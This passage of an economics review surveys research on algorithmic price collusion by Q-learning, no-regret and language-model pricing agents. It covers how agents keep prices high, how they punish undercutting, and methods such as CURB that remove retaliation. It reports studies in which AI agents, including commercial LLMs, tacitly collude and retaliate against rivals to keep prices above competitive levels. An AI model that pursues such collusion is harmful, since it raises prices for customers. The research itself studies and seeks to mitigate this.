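A seller whose program reacts automatically can commit to a rule instead of a single price. Brown and MacKay show that two sellers can sustain the cartel price this way. In their example, each seller's program charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price, so both charge 1.50. If one seller cuts its price to 1.20, the other's program cuts to 1.40, and the first seller earns 1.44 instead of 1.50. The programs don't punish rivals for past prices, and neither seller can gain by changing its own program.

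*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) examines what happens if only one seller has such a program. In its main example, each seller earns 0.75 in equilibrium and 1 in a cartel, where both charge 2. A seller whose program commits it to a price but has no speed advantage becomes the leader and earns 0.76. If the program instead reacts instantly but makes no lasting commitment, the seller becomes a follower and earns 0.82.

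A program with both features can earn far more. It charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise switches at once to its best response. The rival earns 0.76 by charging 2.15 and could not earn more at any other price, so it charges 2.15. The seller with the program then earns 1.21, well above its cartel share.

Two claims of 1.21 would exceed the cartel's profit of 2, but a seller can impose such a rule only on a slower rival. The slower seller can claim 0.76 by leading, so the claims total 1.97, which is less than 2, and the core is not empty. The cartel can survive if it gives the fast seller at least 1.21. If it breaks up, customers are worse off than under the cartel.

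The rival does not have to understand the rule. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that moves its price in whichever direction last raised its profit, unaware that another seller is reacting. If both sellers learned this way, they would end up at the equilibrium price of 1. If the fast program instead always charges about 92% of the rival's price, the rival earns more by charging more, and its price climbs to 1.73. The fast seller then earns about 1.07, still more than its cartel share.

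### Leading a no-regret learner

One class of learning algorithms, called no-regret algorithms, is guaranteed to respond to a leader. An algorithm's regret is the extra profit it would have made by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rival actually charged. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per period shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of the same good. One deploys a no-regret algorithm (the learner), and the other then chooses how to price against it. Customers together buy one unit per period from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1. The sellers have no costs, so the monopoly price is 1 and the equilibrium price is close to 0.

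If the second seller always charges the same price, the learner will settle just below it and take all the sales. The second seller does better if it picks a price at random between 0 and 1 each period. At a price of p, the learner then sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so a learner with no regret must end up charging close to 1/2 almost all the time, which earns it 1/4 per period. The second seller makes the sale whenever its random price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8 per period. Customers pay 3/8 on average, even though the second seller ignores everything the learner does.

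Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above cost if the second seller does at least as well as it would with random pricing. Suppose the second seller earns c per period. It must then charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of periods, since it could not average c otherwise. The learner could have earned at least c²/8 by always charging c/2, so its no-regret guarantee ensures that it earns at least almost that much. This minimum is only 0.002 when c is 1/8, but it does not shrink towards zero as the possible prices become more finely spaced.

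The best random strategy earns much more. With continuous prices, the second seller should charge more than p with probability 1/(ep), for every p from 1/e (about 0.37) up to 1. The learner then earns 1/e at any price in that range, and a slight change to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller makes the sale whenever its price is lower, and also earns 1/e on average. Customers pay about 0.74 on average. In numerical calculations with up to 200 possible prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same profits.

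The second seller earns a leader's profit although it chose its strategy last. It leads because the learner adapts to the second seller's prices, while the second seller does not react to the learner's. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved more generally in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that a player can secure almost the full leader's payoff per period against any no-regret learner. A strategy that changes over time can sometimes earn more, and *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) examines when.

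Some learners have a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, which means that they could not have gained even by replacing every use of one price with another. Against such a learner, the second seller can do no better than drawing its prices from a fixed probability distribution. The learner's algorithm is also a best response to that strategy, so neither seller has a reason to change its program. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that high prices can persist without threats, even when both sellers maximise their profits.

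High prices in this market depend on the sellers using different kinds of algorithm. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level. The same happens if both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, a common type that rarely charges a price that would have earned clearly less than another against the rival's past prices. The results for a single learner also hold when some buyers choose the more expensive seller, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price. But these results do not automatically apply to Q-learners or language-model agents, neither of which has a no-regret guarantee.

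A leader with several followers does not have the same guarantee. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader earns strictly less than the Stackelberg payoff. The learners may settle into correlated choices instead of the equilibrium that the leader expects. A breakaway group facing many outsiders may therefore be unable to secure the worth that the leader core assigns to it, even if every outsider runs a no-regret algorithm.

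### Leaving a cartel and softening competition

In the leader core, a firm can leave the cartel by acting as a leader, while in the price-setting models an asymmetry between leader and follower raises prices. The two ideas are compatible because the benchmark for the profit from leading is a share of the cartel's profit in the core and equilibrium profit in the price-setting models.

| Market with two firms | Equilibrium profit of each firm | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Cartel share |
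|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Slow seller leads a fast one | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.56 | 1.50 |
| Seller commits to a price | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Fast seller commits to a rule | 0.75 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Random prices against a no-regret learner | About 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

In the price markets, both firms earn more when one leads and the other follows than they do in equilibrium, so two competing agents can profit from ending up in these roles. But a leader that only commits to a price, or to a random mix of prices, earns less than its cartel share, so it has no reason to leave a cartel to lead. In these markets, only the fast seller that commits to a rule earns more as a leader than in the cartel, and it does so by raising its rival's price above the cartel level.

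### Choosing how an agent learns

Firms also influence who leads when they choose their agents' settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a game between two designers of Q-learners. Each designer sets how fast the agent learns, how often it tries a random price and how much it values future profit. The agents sell the same good at whole-number prices from 0 to 6, and the one with the lower price gets all the sales. Carissimo and colleagues simulated all one million pairs of settings, with 40 runs of 40,000 periods for each pair, and counted the profits made during learning.

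The only equilibrium between the designers is symmetric. In it, both agents choose a random price about 28% of the time and put little weight on future profits, and their average profit is only slightly above the competitive level. In the most profitable pairs of settings, one agent learns fast, explores often and puts a lot of weight on future profits. The other learns slowly, explores little and puts little weight on future profits, and it earns more than the first.

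This does not necessarily make the slow agent the leader, because in some of these pairs the fast agent's prices are highly random and the slow one learns to exploit them. The slow agent is then more like the no-regret learner that earned twice as much as a rival setting uniformly random prices.

The profitable pairs are also not equilibria, because at least one designer could gain by changing its agent's settings. Carissimo and colleagues therefore argue that strongly collusive prices require the designers to coordinate. In Brown and MacKay's model, by contrast, firms choose different speeds without coordinating. The designers' incentives might also change if they ignored profits made during training, as most earlier studies of Q-learners did.

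Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, examine a more basic choice, whether a seller's program should take rivals' prices into account at all. Their sellers estimate demand from past sales, charge the price that looks best and add small random changes in order to keep learning. A program that ignores rivals' prices can misjudge its own customers. In one of their examples, two sellers each sell 2.5 − (own price) + 0.4 × (rival's price), plus random variation. If the rival's price tends to rise by r whenever a seller's own price rises by 1, the seller appears to lose only 1 − 0.4r sales instead of 1. If both sellers make this mistake, they settle at a price of

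2.5/(1.6 − 0.4r).

The price is the equilibrium price of 1.56 when r = 0 and the cartel price of 2.08 when r = 1. The sellers charge more than the equilibrium price because their prices happened to move together while they were learning, not because either one is leading or punishing the other.

In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, most runs end above the equilibrium price when both sellers experiment equally. If one seller varies its price much more than the other, it learns its true best response, and prices end close to equilibrium. The less active seller keeps misjudging its demand and loses profit, so each has a reason to experiment more than its rival. If both experiment persistently, prices converge to the equilibrium, but the experiments reduce their profits.

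A seller that includes its rival's prices in its estimates avoids this loss. Wu and Zeevi find that doing so is the better choice whatever the rival does, and that prices then converge to the competitive level. Their proofs assume limits on how strongly the sellers affect each other, though their simulations suggest the results hold more widely.

Even these better-informed sellers do not lead, because they predict their rivals' next prices from past averages and respond to that prediction without considering how their own price will influence those rivals. In the example above, a seller that did consider this would charge 1.63 instead of 1.56 and earn only 0.2% more.

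## How cartels of reinforcement learners respond to deviation

Trained agents may not give the best responses that a leader expects. Researchers can measure their actual responses by forcing one agent to change its price and recording what the others do.

### A forced price cut

The experiments that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020 set the pattern for most later work. Two Q-learners sell differentiated goods at a unit cost of 1. They choose among 15 prices, which run from just below the one-period equilibrium price of 1.47 to just above 1.92, the price that maximizes joint profit. The agents have a discount factor of 0.95 and start by pricing entirely at random. In period t, the chance of a random price is e^(−βt). With the main experiment's β of 0.000004, this chance falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. Training ends once both agents' preferred prices in every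 situation have stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

Over 1,000 runs, the collusion index averages 0.85 with two firms. It falls to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Part of the decline comes from poorer learning, because adding a third firm enlarges each agent's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000. When the agents explore more, the index for three firms rises to nearly 0.75.

To see what supports these prices, the researchers held both learned strategies fixed and made one agent undercut for one period. The agent charged the price that would earn it the most if the rival did not react, then returned to its learned strategy.

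In pairs that had settled at 1.78, such a cut earned about 10% more for one period. The rival responded by lowering its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The deviating agent also took part in the price war. It raised its price again after a large cut and lowered it further after a small one, and on average ended up just above its rival. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the deviating agent lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. Across all the runs, punishment made the cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. A cut that lasted five periods set off a similar price war.

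The agents never learned to punish a deviation forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that such a strategy would not last through training, because a random price would eventually trigger the punishment and leave both agents punishing each other permanently.

The researchers also calculated each agent's most profitable long-run plan against its rival's fixed strategy. The possible plans included charging the same price for ever. In about half of the runs, both agents were already following a most profitable plan, and on average an agent's own strategy earned only 0.2% less than the best plan. An agent that tried to lead a trained rival would therefore gain almost nothing, as long as the rival had stopped learning.

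Punishment is weaker when the set of competitors changes. If one firm enters and leaves the market at random, staying in or out for an average of 1,000 periods or more, the index drops below 0.60 and deviations are profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

Unequal costs reduce collusion less. When one firm's unit cost falls from 1 to 0.25, the index declines from 0.85 to 0.71. The agents cannot pay each other, and the less efficient firm gets a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion. In the quantity markets above, the low-cost firm could claim more by leaving the cartel.

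In Klein's (2021) *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, two Q-learners take turns setting prices, so each is briefly committed to its price while the rival responds. Carissimo and colleagues report that Klein's agents learn Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one raises its price and the cycle restarts. Calvano and colleagues question whether fast software would commit in this way. They also cite theory and a laboratory experiment suggesting that short commitments help sellers coordinate on high prices.

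### Agents that choose quantities

Among the results on the core, those for quantity competition leave the least room for a stable cartel. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learners in this setting generally learned to restrict output, but usually by less than a full cartel would.

This shortfall matters because, in the standard quantity market, a lone leader's profit equals its share of the full cartel's profit. Agents that collude only partially earn less than that on average, so at least one of them would gain by leading. In the earlier two-firm example, if both agents produce 0.27 instead of 0.25, each earns 0.124. Either could earn 0.125 by committing to 0.5 if its rival played its best response.

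Waltman and Kaymak's agents restricted output even without the threat of punishment. Calvano and colleagues point out that output fell even further below the equilibrium level when the agents had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. An agent without memory cannot retaliate against a particular move, because it has no record of it. Calvano and colleagues therefore suspect that these agents had failed to learn their best strategy.

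### Defended prices or unfinished learning

Economists call collusion genuine if agents have learned that a price cut brings punishment, and spurious if they have not discovered that a cut would be profitable. Customers pay more in both cases, but spurious collusion should end as soon as one agent makes that discovery.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial intelligence: Can seemingly collusive outcomes be avoided?*, attribute the high prices to exploration that fades away. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, summarise Abada and Lambin's argument that the apparent rewards and punishments may be a by-product of the learning process. On this view, a forced price cut produces what looks like a price war, but the agents' high prices did not arise from fear of one.

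Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial intelligence, algorithm design, and pricing*, let agents use economic theory to work out what every other price would have earned in a period, and update those estimates as well as the one for the price they charged. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that this makes learning much faster and typically brings prices down to the one-period equilibrium. According to Carissimo and colleagues, when Asker and colleagues' agents updated only the estimate for the price they charged, they settled on high prices even without memory.

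Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the difference comes from how the agents explore. They distinguish random from mechanical exploration, and maintain that agents that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

Their 2020 experiments illustrate both kinds. If an agent's table starts with very high estimates, every price it tries earns less than estimated, so it moves on to another one without any random choices. Agents that explored only in this way learned to collude almost perfectly. Agents without memory that explored at random earned profits only slightly higher than rounding to the available prices would explain. Short-sighted agents also priced close to the equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.35, the index was 0.16, and rounding alone could account for 0.12.

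Two more findings support the view that punishment matters in the main experiment. Across learning and exploration rates, agents that punished more harshly also earned more, with a correlation of 0.76. After small price cuts, both agents then charged less than the forced price, which would be unlikely if they were merely returning to their earlier prices.

The best-response calculations show that, after training, a typical agent could have gained very little profit by switching to its best response, so it had almost no reason to abandon the high prices on its own. These findings do not show that agents learned high prices *because* of punishment, a claim that Abada and Lambin dispute.

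Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object in *Artificial collusion* that firms also choose which program to use. As Frick explains their argument, a rational firm would not rely on two Q-learners reaching a high price together if a competitor can profitably exploit a Q-learner during training. The choice of learning programs can be stable if firms are patient or the programs learn fast enough. Calvano and colleagues found little scope for exploiting their agents after training, but left open whether a rival could exploit them during training.

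### Opponents not met in training

A firm would probably train its program in a simulation before using it against real competitors, which would not be the ones in the simulation. To test this situation, Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners and let them keep learning but not exploring. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose quickly. The agents finished learning in less than a tenth of the original time, with profits somewhat below their previous level. When they explored again, profits returned to that level.

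According to Carissimo and colleagues, Eschenbaum and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately but with the same learning settings. When these agents met, more competitive prices replaced the stable high ones.

So a trained agent's strategy depends on the partner it learned with. Replacing that partner can disrupt the cartel even if the new agent isn't designed to undercut and would earn no extra profit by doing so. The core doesn't account for this kind of breakdown, because it assumes that firms leave a cartel only for a higher profit. The recovery in Calvano and colleagues' experiment suggests that the disruption may be temporary if both agents keep learning.

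### Agents that never stop exploring

Customers and costs change, so a pricing program may have to keep trying new prices. Meylahn and Schäfer study Q-learners that never stop exploring. These agents never settle permanently on a strategy, so the measure of collusion is the share of time they spend cooperating.

The setting is the prisoner's dilemma, a game with two actions. Each player earns R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the other earns S, where T > R > P > S. In a market, cooperating would mean charging the cartel price. Each agent remembers only the previous period, so it has 16 possible strategies.

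The win-stay, lose-shift strategy can sustain cooperation. An agent cooperates if both agents took the same action in the previous period, and defects otherwise. If one agent defects alone, both defect in the next period and then cooperate again.

Because the agents keep experimenting, their profit estimates fluctuate. An agent changes its strategy when a fluctuation makes the worse action look better. This is less likely if the worse action costs a lot. Ignoring exploration, an agent that cooperates once while both otherwise always defect loses P − S. An agent that defects once from win-stay, lose-shift gains T − R now and loses δ(R − P) in the next period. Cooperation should therefore be the more stable of the two if

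δ(R − P) − (T − R) > P − S.

For example, if T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, cooperation should dominate when δ is above 0.43. Meylahn and Schäfer's full formula also accounts for the agents' random moves, which raise the threshold to 0.54 if each agent acts at random 10% of the time and to 0.71 if each does so 20% of the time.

They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten starting points for each and 200 million periods per run. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A perfect score is 1, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up less than half of the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would take up at least half. In many of the remaining cases, only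 one agent defected in a good share of the periods, and each was the defector equally often.

The deviations in this study are the agents' own experiments. With 10% exploration, each agent takes the action it considers worse in 5% of periods, so both do so together about once in 400 periods. Both agents keep learning throughout. Under win-stay, lose-shift, agents punish a lone defection but not a joint one, because they cooperate whenever both took the same action in the previous period.

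A deviator that always defected against a rival with a fixed win-stay, lose-shift strategy would earn T and P in turn, an average of 0.55 in the example, compared with 0.80 from cooperating. If the rival kept learning, it would eventually defect all the time too, and the deviator's profit would fall to 0.10.

The formula is less favourable to cartels in the markets considered earlier. Suppose the firms in the two-firm quantity market can produce only 1/4 or 1/3. A firm that defects alone gains 1/72 and loses the same amount to punishment one period later, so win-stay, lose-shift fails to deter cheating if firms discount future profits at all. Now suppose the only prices in Calvano and colleagues' market are 1.47 and 1.92. With δ = 0.95, an agent that cuts its price alone loses 0.08 in total, while one that raises its price alone from equilibrium loses 0.11. The formula predicts that equilibrium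 pricing would dominate in both markets. But an agent with 15 prices can use harsher or longer punishments, so we cannot infer from this what Calvano and colleagues' agents would do if they never stopped exploring.

### Faster learners

A million periods of learning would take a firm more than a century if each period lasted an hour. Frick therefore tried soft actor-critic, a more modern method, in the same market. Each agent has one neural network that estimates the long-run profit from each price and another that chooses a price in response to the previous prices. What an agent learns about one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. The agent explores more when it is less sure what to do.

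Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods, or just under six years if prices are set hourly. The pairs' collusion index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.30, which is lower than the 0.40 that agents would reach by choosing prices at random.

In the deviation test, Frick switched off learning and let the agents play for 50 periods. One agent then charged the price that maximized its one-period profit against its rival's last price, and afterwards returned to its learned strategy. This deviation was unprofitable in 36% of tests. Frick describes these cases as mutual best responses, but the figure counts each agent separately. Two agents' strategies are mutual best responses only if the deviation is unprofitable for both, so this can be true of at most 36% of pairs.

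Interpreting the test also requires knowing the price level, because a price cut near equilibrium brings in little even if nobody punishes it. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to equilibrium, 41% of deviations were unprofitable.

When a deviation was profitable, the typical gain was a few hundredths of a percent or less. This is partly because Frick averages the gain over 100 periods, so a 10% higher profit in one period counts as only 0.1%. Small gains can still matter to a firm that can repeat them, so Frick also tested deviations lasting five periods. Of the deviations that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83% were still unprofitable when they lasted five.

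In the successful cases, the rival cut its price after the deviation, and the two agents then gradually raised their prices, each matching the other. But in the run that Frick examines in detail, the agents could settle at either of two price levels. They returned to the higher level after a small deviation, but after a larger deviation they moved to a level near the one-period equilibrium and stayed there. So a single period of very low prices could end this cartel even though nobody gained from it, at least while the agents were not learning.

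With three agents, the average index was about 0.25, and 30% of the tests showed no gain from deviating. Only one agent deviated at a time. With four agents, punishment took about 100,000 periods to emerge.

Frick also mentions another learning method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached an index above 0.80 in about 5,000 periods. Its agents charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so any competitor could have undercut them without retaliation, even though their prices alone would make them look like the more successful cartel.

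### Taking retaliation away

If punishment supports high prices, removing the punishment should lower them. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, designed a training method called CURB to remove it. CURB classes a price as a defection if it is below the recent median. It then compares how an agent prices after its rival's defections with how the agent prices otherwise. The more the two differ, the larger the penalty CURB subtracts from the agent's reward.

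Every 100 periods, the program also adds five invented experiences to the agent's training, in which the agent undercuts its rivals and nobody retaliates. This teaches the agent what an unpunished price cut would earn.

In a two-firm market like that of Calvano and colleagues, the collusion index was 0.88 without intervention and 0.003 with both parts of CURB. The penalty alone lowered the index only partially, and the invented experiences alone left it close to 0.88.

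Without the penalty, when one agent was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its price too, and both prices recovered within a few periods. With a strong penalty, the rival did not react.

High prices can therefore partly persist after retaliation is lost. Sivachandran and Paleja anticipate this, noting that two agents that no longer respond to each other might both settle on the monopoly price and never find out that undercutting is profitable. Critics call this spurious collusion. The other result, that invented experiences do little by themselves, suggests that real punishment can teach agents not to undercut even if their training also includes price cuts that went unpunished. Both explanations of high prices seem to apply to the same agents. The evidence is not quite conclusive, because the comparison of the two parts used a penalty strength of 0.2 and the forced deviation used 0.5.

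Sivachandran and Paleja also prove that a large enough penalty rules out two-firm cartels that depend on punishment. The proof applies only when the penalty strength is at least the gap between a firm's highest and lowest possible profit. In this price market, that gap is roughly one firm's monopoly profit, and the strongest penalty in the experiments was half that. The experiments therefore show that weaker penalties can work, but the proof does not explain why.

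CURB also brought the index close to zero with three price-setting firms and with two quantity-setting firms, although both cases required the strongest penalty. In the quantity market, hiding rivals' exact output from the agents also reduced collusion, but less than CURB did.

### One agent for a period, or a group for good

Most of these experiments test a much smaller deviation than the permanent departure of a group that the leader core assumes.

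| Experiment | Who deviated | For how long | Rivals still learning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, forced price cut | One agent | One or five periods | No | Price war, then a return to high prices |
| Calvano and colleagues, new partners | No forced deviation, but each agent's partner changed | Permanently | Yes | Index fell from 0.85 to 0.20, then recovered |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | One or both agents, at random | One period at a time, repeatedly | Yes | Cooperation dominated for some payoffs |
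| Frick | One agent | One or five periods | No | One-period deviation unprofitable in 36% of tests |
| Sivachandran and Paleja | One agent | One period | No | Rival retaliated unless a penalty had removed the response |

Calvano and colleagues examined one kind of joint deviation. They started trained pairs of agents from every combination of two prices, including those in which both agents had left the cartel price. In 92% of the runs, the agents returned to their usual prices from every starting point. The agents punished joint deviations much as they punished single ones. But both firms in the market deviated, so there were no outsiders to respond, and both went back to their learned strategies after one period.

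None of these experiments has two or more agents deviate together and hold a new price while the others respond. Theoretical models often leave out this case too. Sivachandran and Paleja build on a class of strategies called simple penal codes, in which each firm has its own punishment for deviating. If two firms deviate at the same time, neither is punished and play continues as before.

In price markets, the missing test may not matter much, because firms earn less by leading than by colluding even partially. A firm that led permanently in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market would charge about 1.64, and its rival's best response would be about 1.55. The leader would earn 0.24 per period, less than the 0.32 that the trained agents earned on average. In the three-firm version, two firms that led together would earn about 0.15 each instead of 0.20.

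A leader could do better in quantity markets, but the agents in Sivachandran and Paleja's version cannot produce as much as a leader would. The price is 200 minus total output. Two firms in a full cartel would produce 50 each, and in the one-period equilibrium each would produce about 67. A leader would commit to 100. But the agents can choose only from a range that spans the cartel and equilibrium quantities, which excludes even 75, the most profitable one-period deviation from the cartel. A leader limited to 67 would earn its equilibrium profit of about 4,440, less than its cartel share of 5,000. To test the leader core, an experiment would have to let one agent hold its output at 100 while its rival continued to learn.

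## How cartels of language-model agents respond to deviation

Unlike a trained Q-learner, a language-model agent has no table of responses that researchers can inspect. The early evidence on what keeps its prices high came largely from the plans it wrote.

Fish and colleagues set the pattern for this research by putting pairs of GPT-4 agents into Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market for 300 periods. In one version of the prompt they stressed long-run profit, and in another they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices were above equilibrium with both prompts, and profits came close to the full-cartel level with the first. Some agents wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. To test whether such remarks affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again.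 Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much.

A written worry about retaliation can raise prices. But only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, and the experiment did not test whether a rival would retaliate.

### Four models in one market

Lee extended the design to four firms and four models: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Each was its provider's cheapest version, with reasoning set as low as the provider allowed. Lee tested markets where all four firms ran the same model, markets where two firms ran one model and two ran another, and one market with all four models. Lee ran each of the 11 possible combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each, and the agents could not communicate. The results cover the last 50 periods of each run. A run counts as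 settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

| Firms in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
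| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The equilibrium price in this market is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Claude agents usually agreed on a single price within 15 periods and then kept it. Half of the DeepSeek markets fell to around the equilibrium price through repeated one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled between 1.60 and 2.20.

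In 14 of the 20 runs with GPT agents, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, so high that many customers stopped buying. The negative index for GPT therefore does not mean that its agents competed. These markets never settled, yet customers paid more than a cartel would have charged. An unstable market can have high prices, contrary to what the third premise suggests.

GPT agents also made the other models' prices less stable. Of the 120 runs without GPT agents, 102 settled, compared with 11 of the 100 runs with them. According to Lee, GPT agents kept moving slightly towards their rivals' prices, and the rivals kept reacting. The core does not account for this kind of instability, just as it does not for Q-learners that met new partners.

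Mixing models did not reduce collusion in general. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixes with Gemini tended to have a higher index than the average for the models involved, and mixes with Claude but not Gemini tended to have a lower one, but no particular mix had a statistically significant effect on Lee's main test after correcting for the number of mixes compared.

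Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found in experiments that differences between agents weakened collusion, although a difference in model size alone had little effect. Pairs of identical, patient GPT-5-mini agents priced 57% above the competitive benchmark, compared with 22% for DeepSeek-R1 pairs.

Results for one model are a poor guide to another, even from the same company. In *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by Fish and others, the collusiveness score was 0.71 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for GPT-4.1 and 0.04 for GPT-5. Lee's ranking of the four companies' models is also based on only one prompt and one market, and more capable versions may behave differently.

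### The price leader earns less

Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before most Gemini and Claude agents stopped adjusting them. Gemini was the price leader in the sense that, because it started highest, markets with two or more Gemini agents tended to settle at higher prices.

It did not gain much from this role. In the two-and-two markets, DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT agents. Lee reports the same order for the market with one agent of each model, but in Lee's figures for that market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek. Fish and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they paired agents with different prompts. The agent with the undercutting prompt charged less than the one with the profit prompt and earned more.

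Lee compares this to the theory of collusive price leadership, in which outsiders earn more than the cartel that holds up the price. The ranking of profits matches, but in that theory the leaders choose the best price available to them, whereas the Gemini agents seem to have given up profit. When paired with DeepSeek agents, they charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents charged 1.79. At exactly those prices, a Gemini firm would earn 0.167 and a DeepSeek firm 0.197. If one Gemini firm matched the lower price and nobody reacted, its profit would rise to 0.187. If both Gemini firms matched it, each firm would earn 0.178.

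No model in any mixed market earned more on average than its full-cartel share of 0.20. DeepSeek agents paired with Gemini earned about 0.19 by staying just below a high price, whereas a lone leader could expect only about 0.08.

### Small undercuts that nobody answers

Lee recorded how agents reacted when a rival first moved at least one cent below them. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude agents cut their own price in the next period about half the time. After that, Gemini agents did so 22% of the time and Claude agents 18%. The rate for DeepSeek agents fell from 63% to 31%.

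These figures probably understate how the agents would react to a serious price cut. If a rival undercuts the monopoly price by one cent, each of the other firms loses less than 1% of its profit, so they have little reason to respond. Many of the recorded undercuts seem to have been about this small. In the later periods, Claude agents lowered their price only 18% of the time but ended up within two cents of the undercutting rival 59% of the time, so in most of the cases where they ended up that close, they must have been that close already.

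A firm that undercuts also faces three rivals. If each had an independent 18% chance of responding, at least one would respond 45% of the time.

### Overlooking a gain or expecting a response

Many of Lee's runs stayed close to the monopoly price for more than 100 periods, although a firm could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. The agents may never have looked for this gain, or they may have expected a price cut to start a price war.

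Either explanation could account for most of these runs. Suppose 150 periods remain and the three rivals eventually match the price of 1.50 permanently, after which each firm earns 0.12. The cut then raises the deviator's total profit only if the rivals take at least about 55 periods to match it. An agent that expected a faster response would be right not to cut its price.

But fear of retaliation cannot explain four of the Gemini markets, where the price stayed at its opening level of 3.00. Each firm earned about 0.03, less than half its equilibrium profit. A firm could have earned about 0.54 by being the only one to cut its price to 1.79. Even if all its rivals had matched the cut at once, it would have earned 0.18, and it would still have earned 0.08 if the market had returned permanently to equilibrium. The agents missed this gain and described their situation as a stable cooperative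 equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

The agents' notes are not a reliable guide to how they priced. The term "price war" appeared in 53% of the DeepSeek agents' notes but only 4% of the Claude agents', although Claude markets were much more collusive. Lee treats the notes as descriptions and not as evidence of what caused the prices.

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) argues that high prices among language models are intentional. In its experiments, five GPT-4 firms choose how much to produce and invest, and keep prices above the competitive level. The paper takes their near-optimal investment decisions as a sign that they could also have found the equilibrium. This does not establish intent, because an agent may invest well without ever trying the output that would earn it more.

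### Forcing an agent to cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) apply the forced-deviation test to language models. They copy a running two-firm market, including the agents' notes and the random seeds for their future answers. In the copy, they make one agent cut its price for one period. They measure the rival's response as the difference between its later prices in the two versions.

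For example, suppose both agents charge 1.81 and one of them cuts to 1.63. If the rival also cuts to 1.63, its response is 1 per unit of the original cut. A rival that only maximised its current profit would lower its price by about 0.3 to 0.4 per unit, because prices are strategic complements. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only if it is clearly larger than this and the original cut is not profitable.

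This baseline casts doubt on one of Fish and colleagues' findings. They estimated that a GPT-4 agent with the profit prompt lowered its price by about 10 cents for each dollar its rival had cut in the previous period, and read this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found a stronger link, 21 cents, for an agent that had no reason to punish its rival because they had told it to care only about the current period.

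Of the nine models that Tran and Yu tested with prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 enforced high prices. It used a high level of reasoning and matched a 10% cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01. Tran and Yu then rebuilt one of its high-price sessions with the same history and notes, but told the agents that only current profit counted. The response fell to 0.40, which is about the best response. The agent's notes still included an instruction to match price cuts, but the agent matched them fully only when future profits counted.

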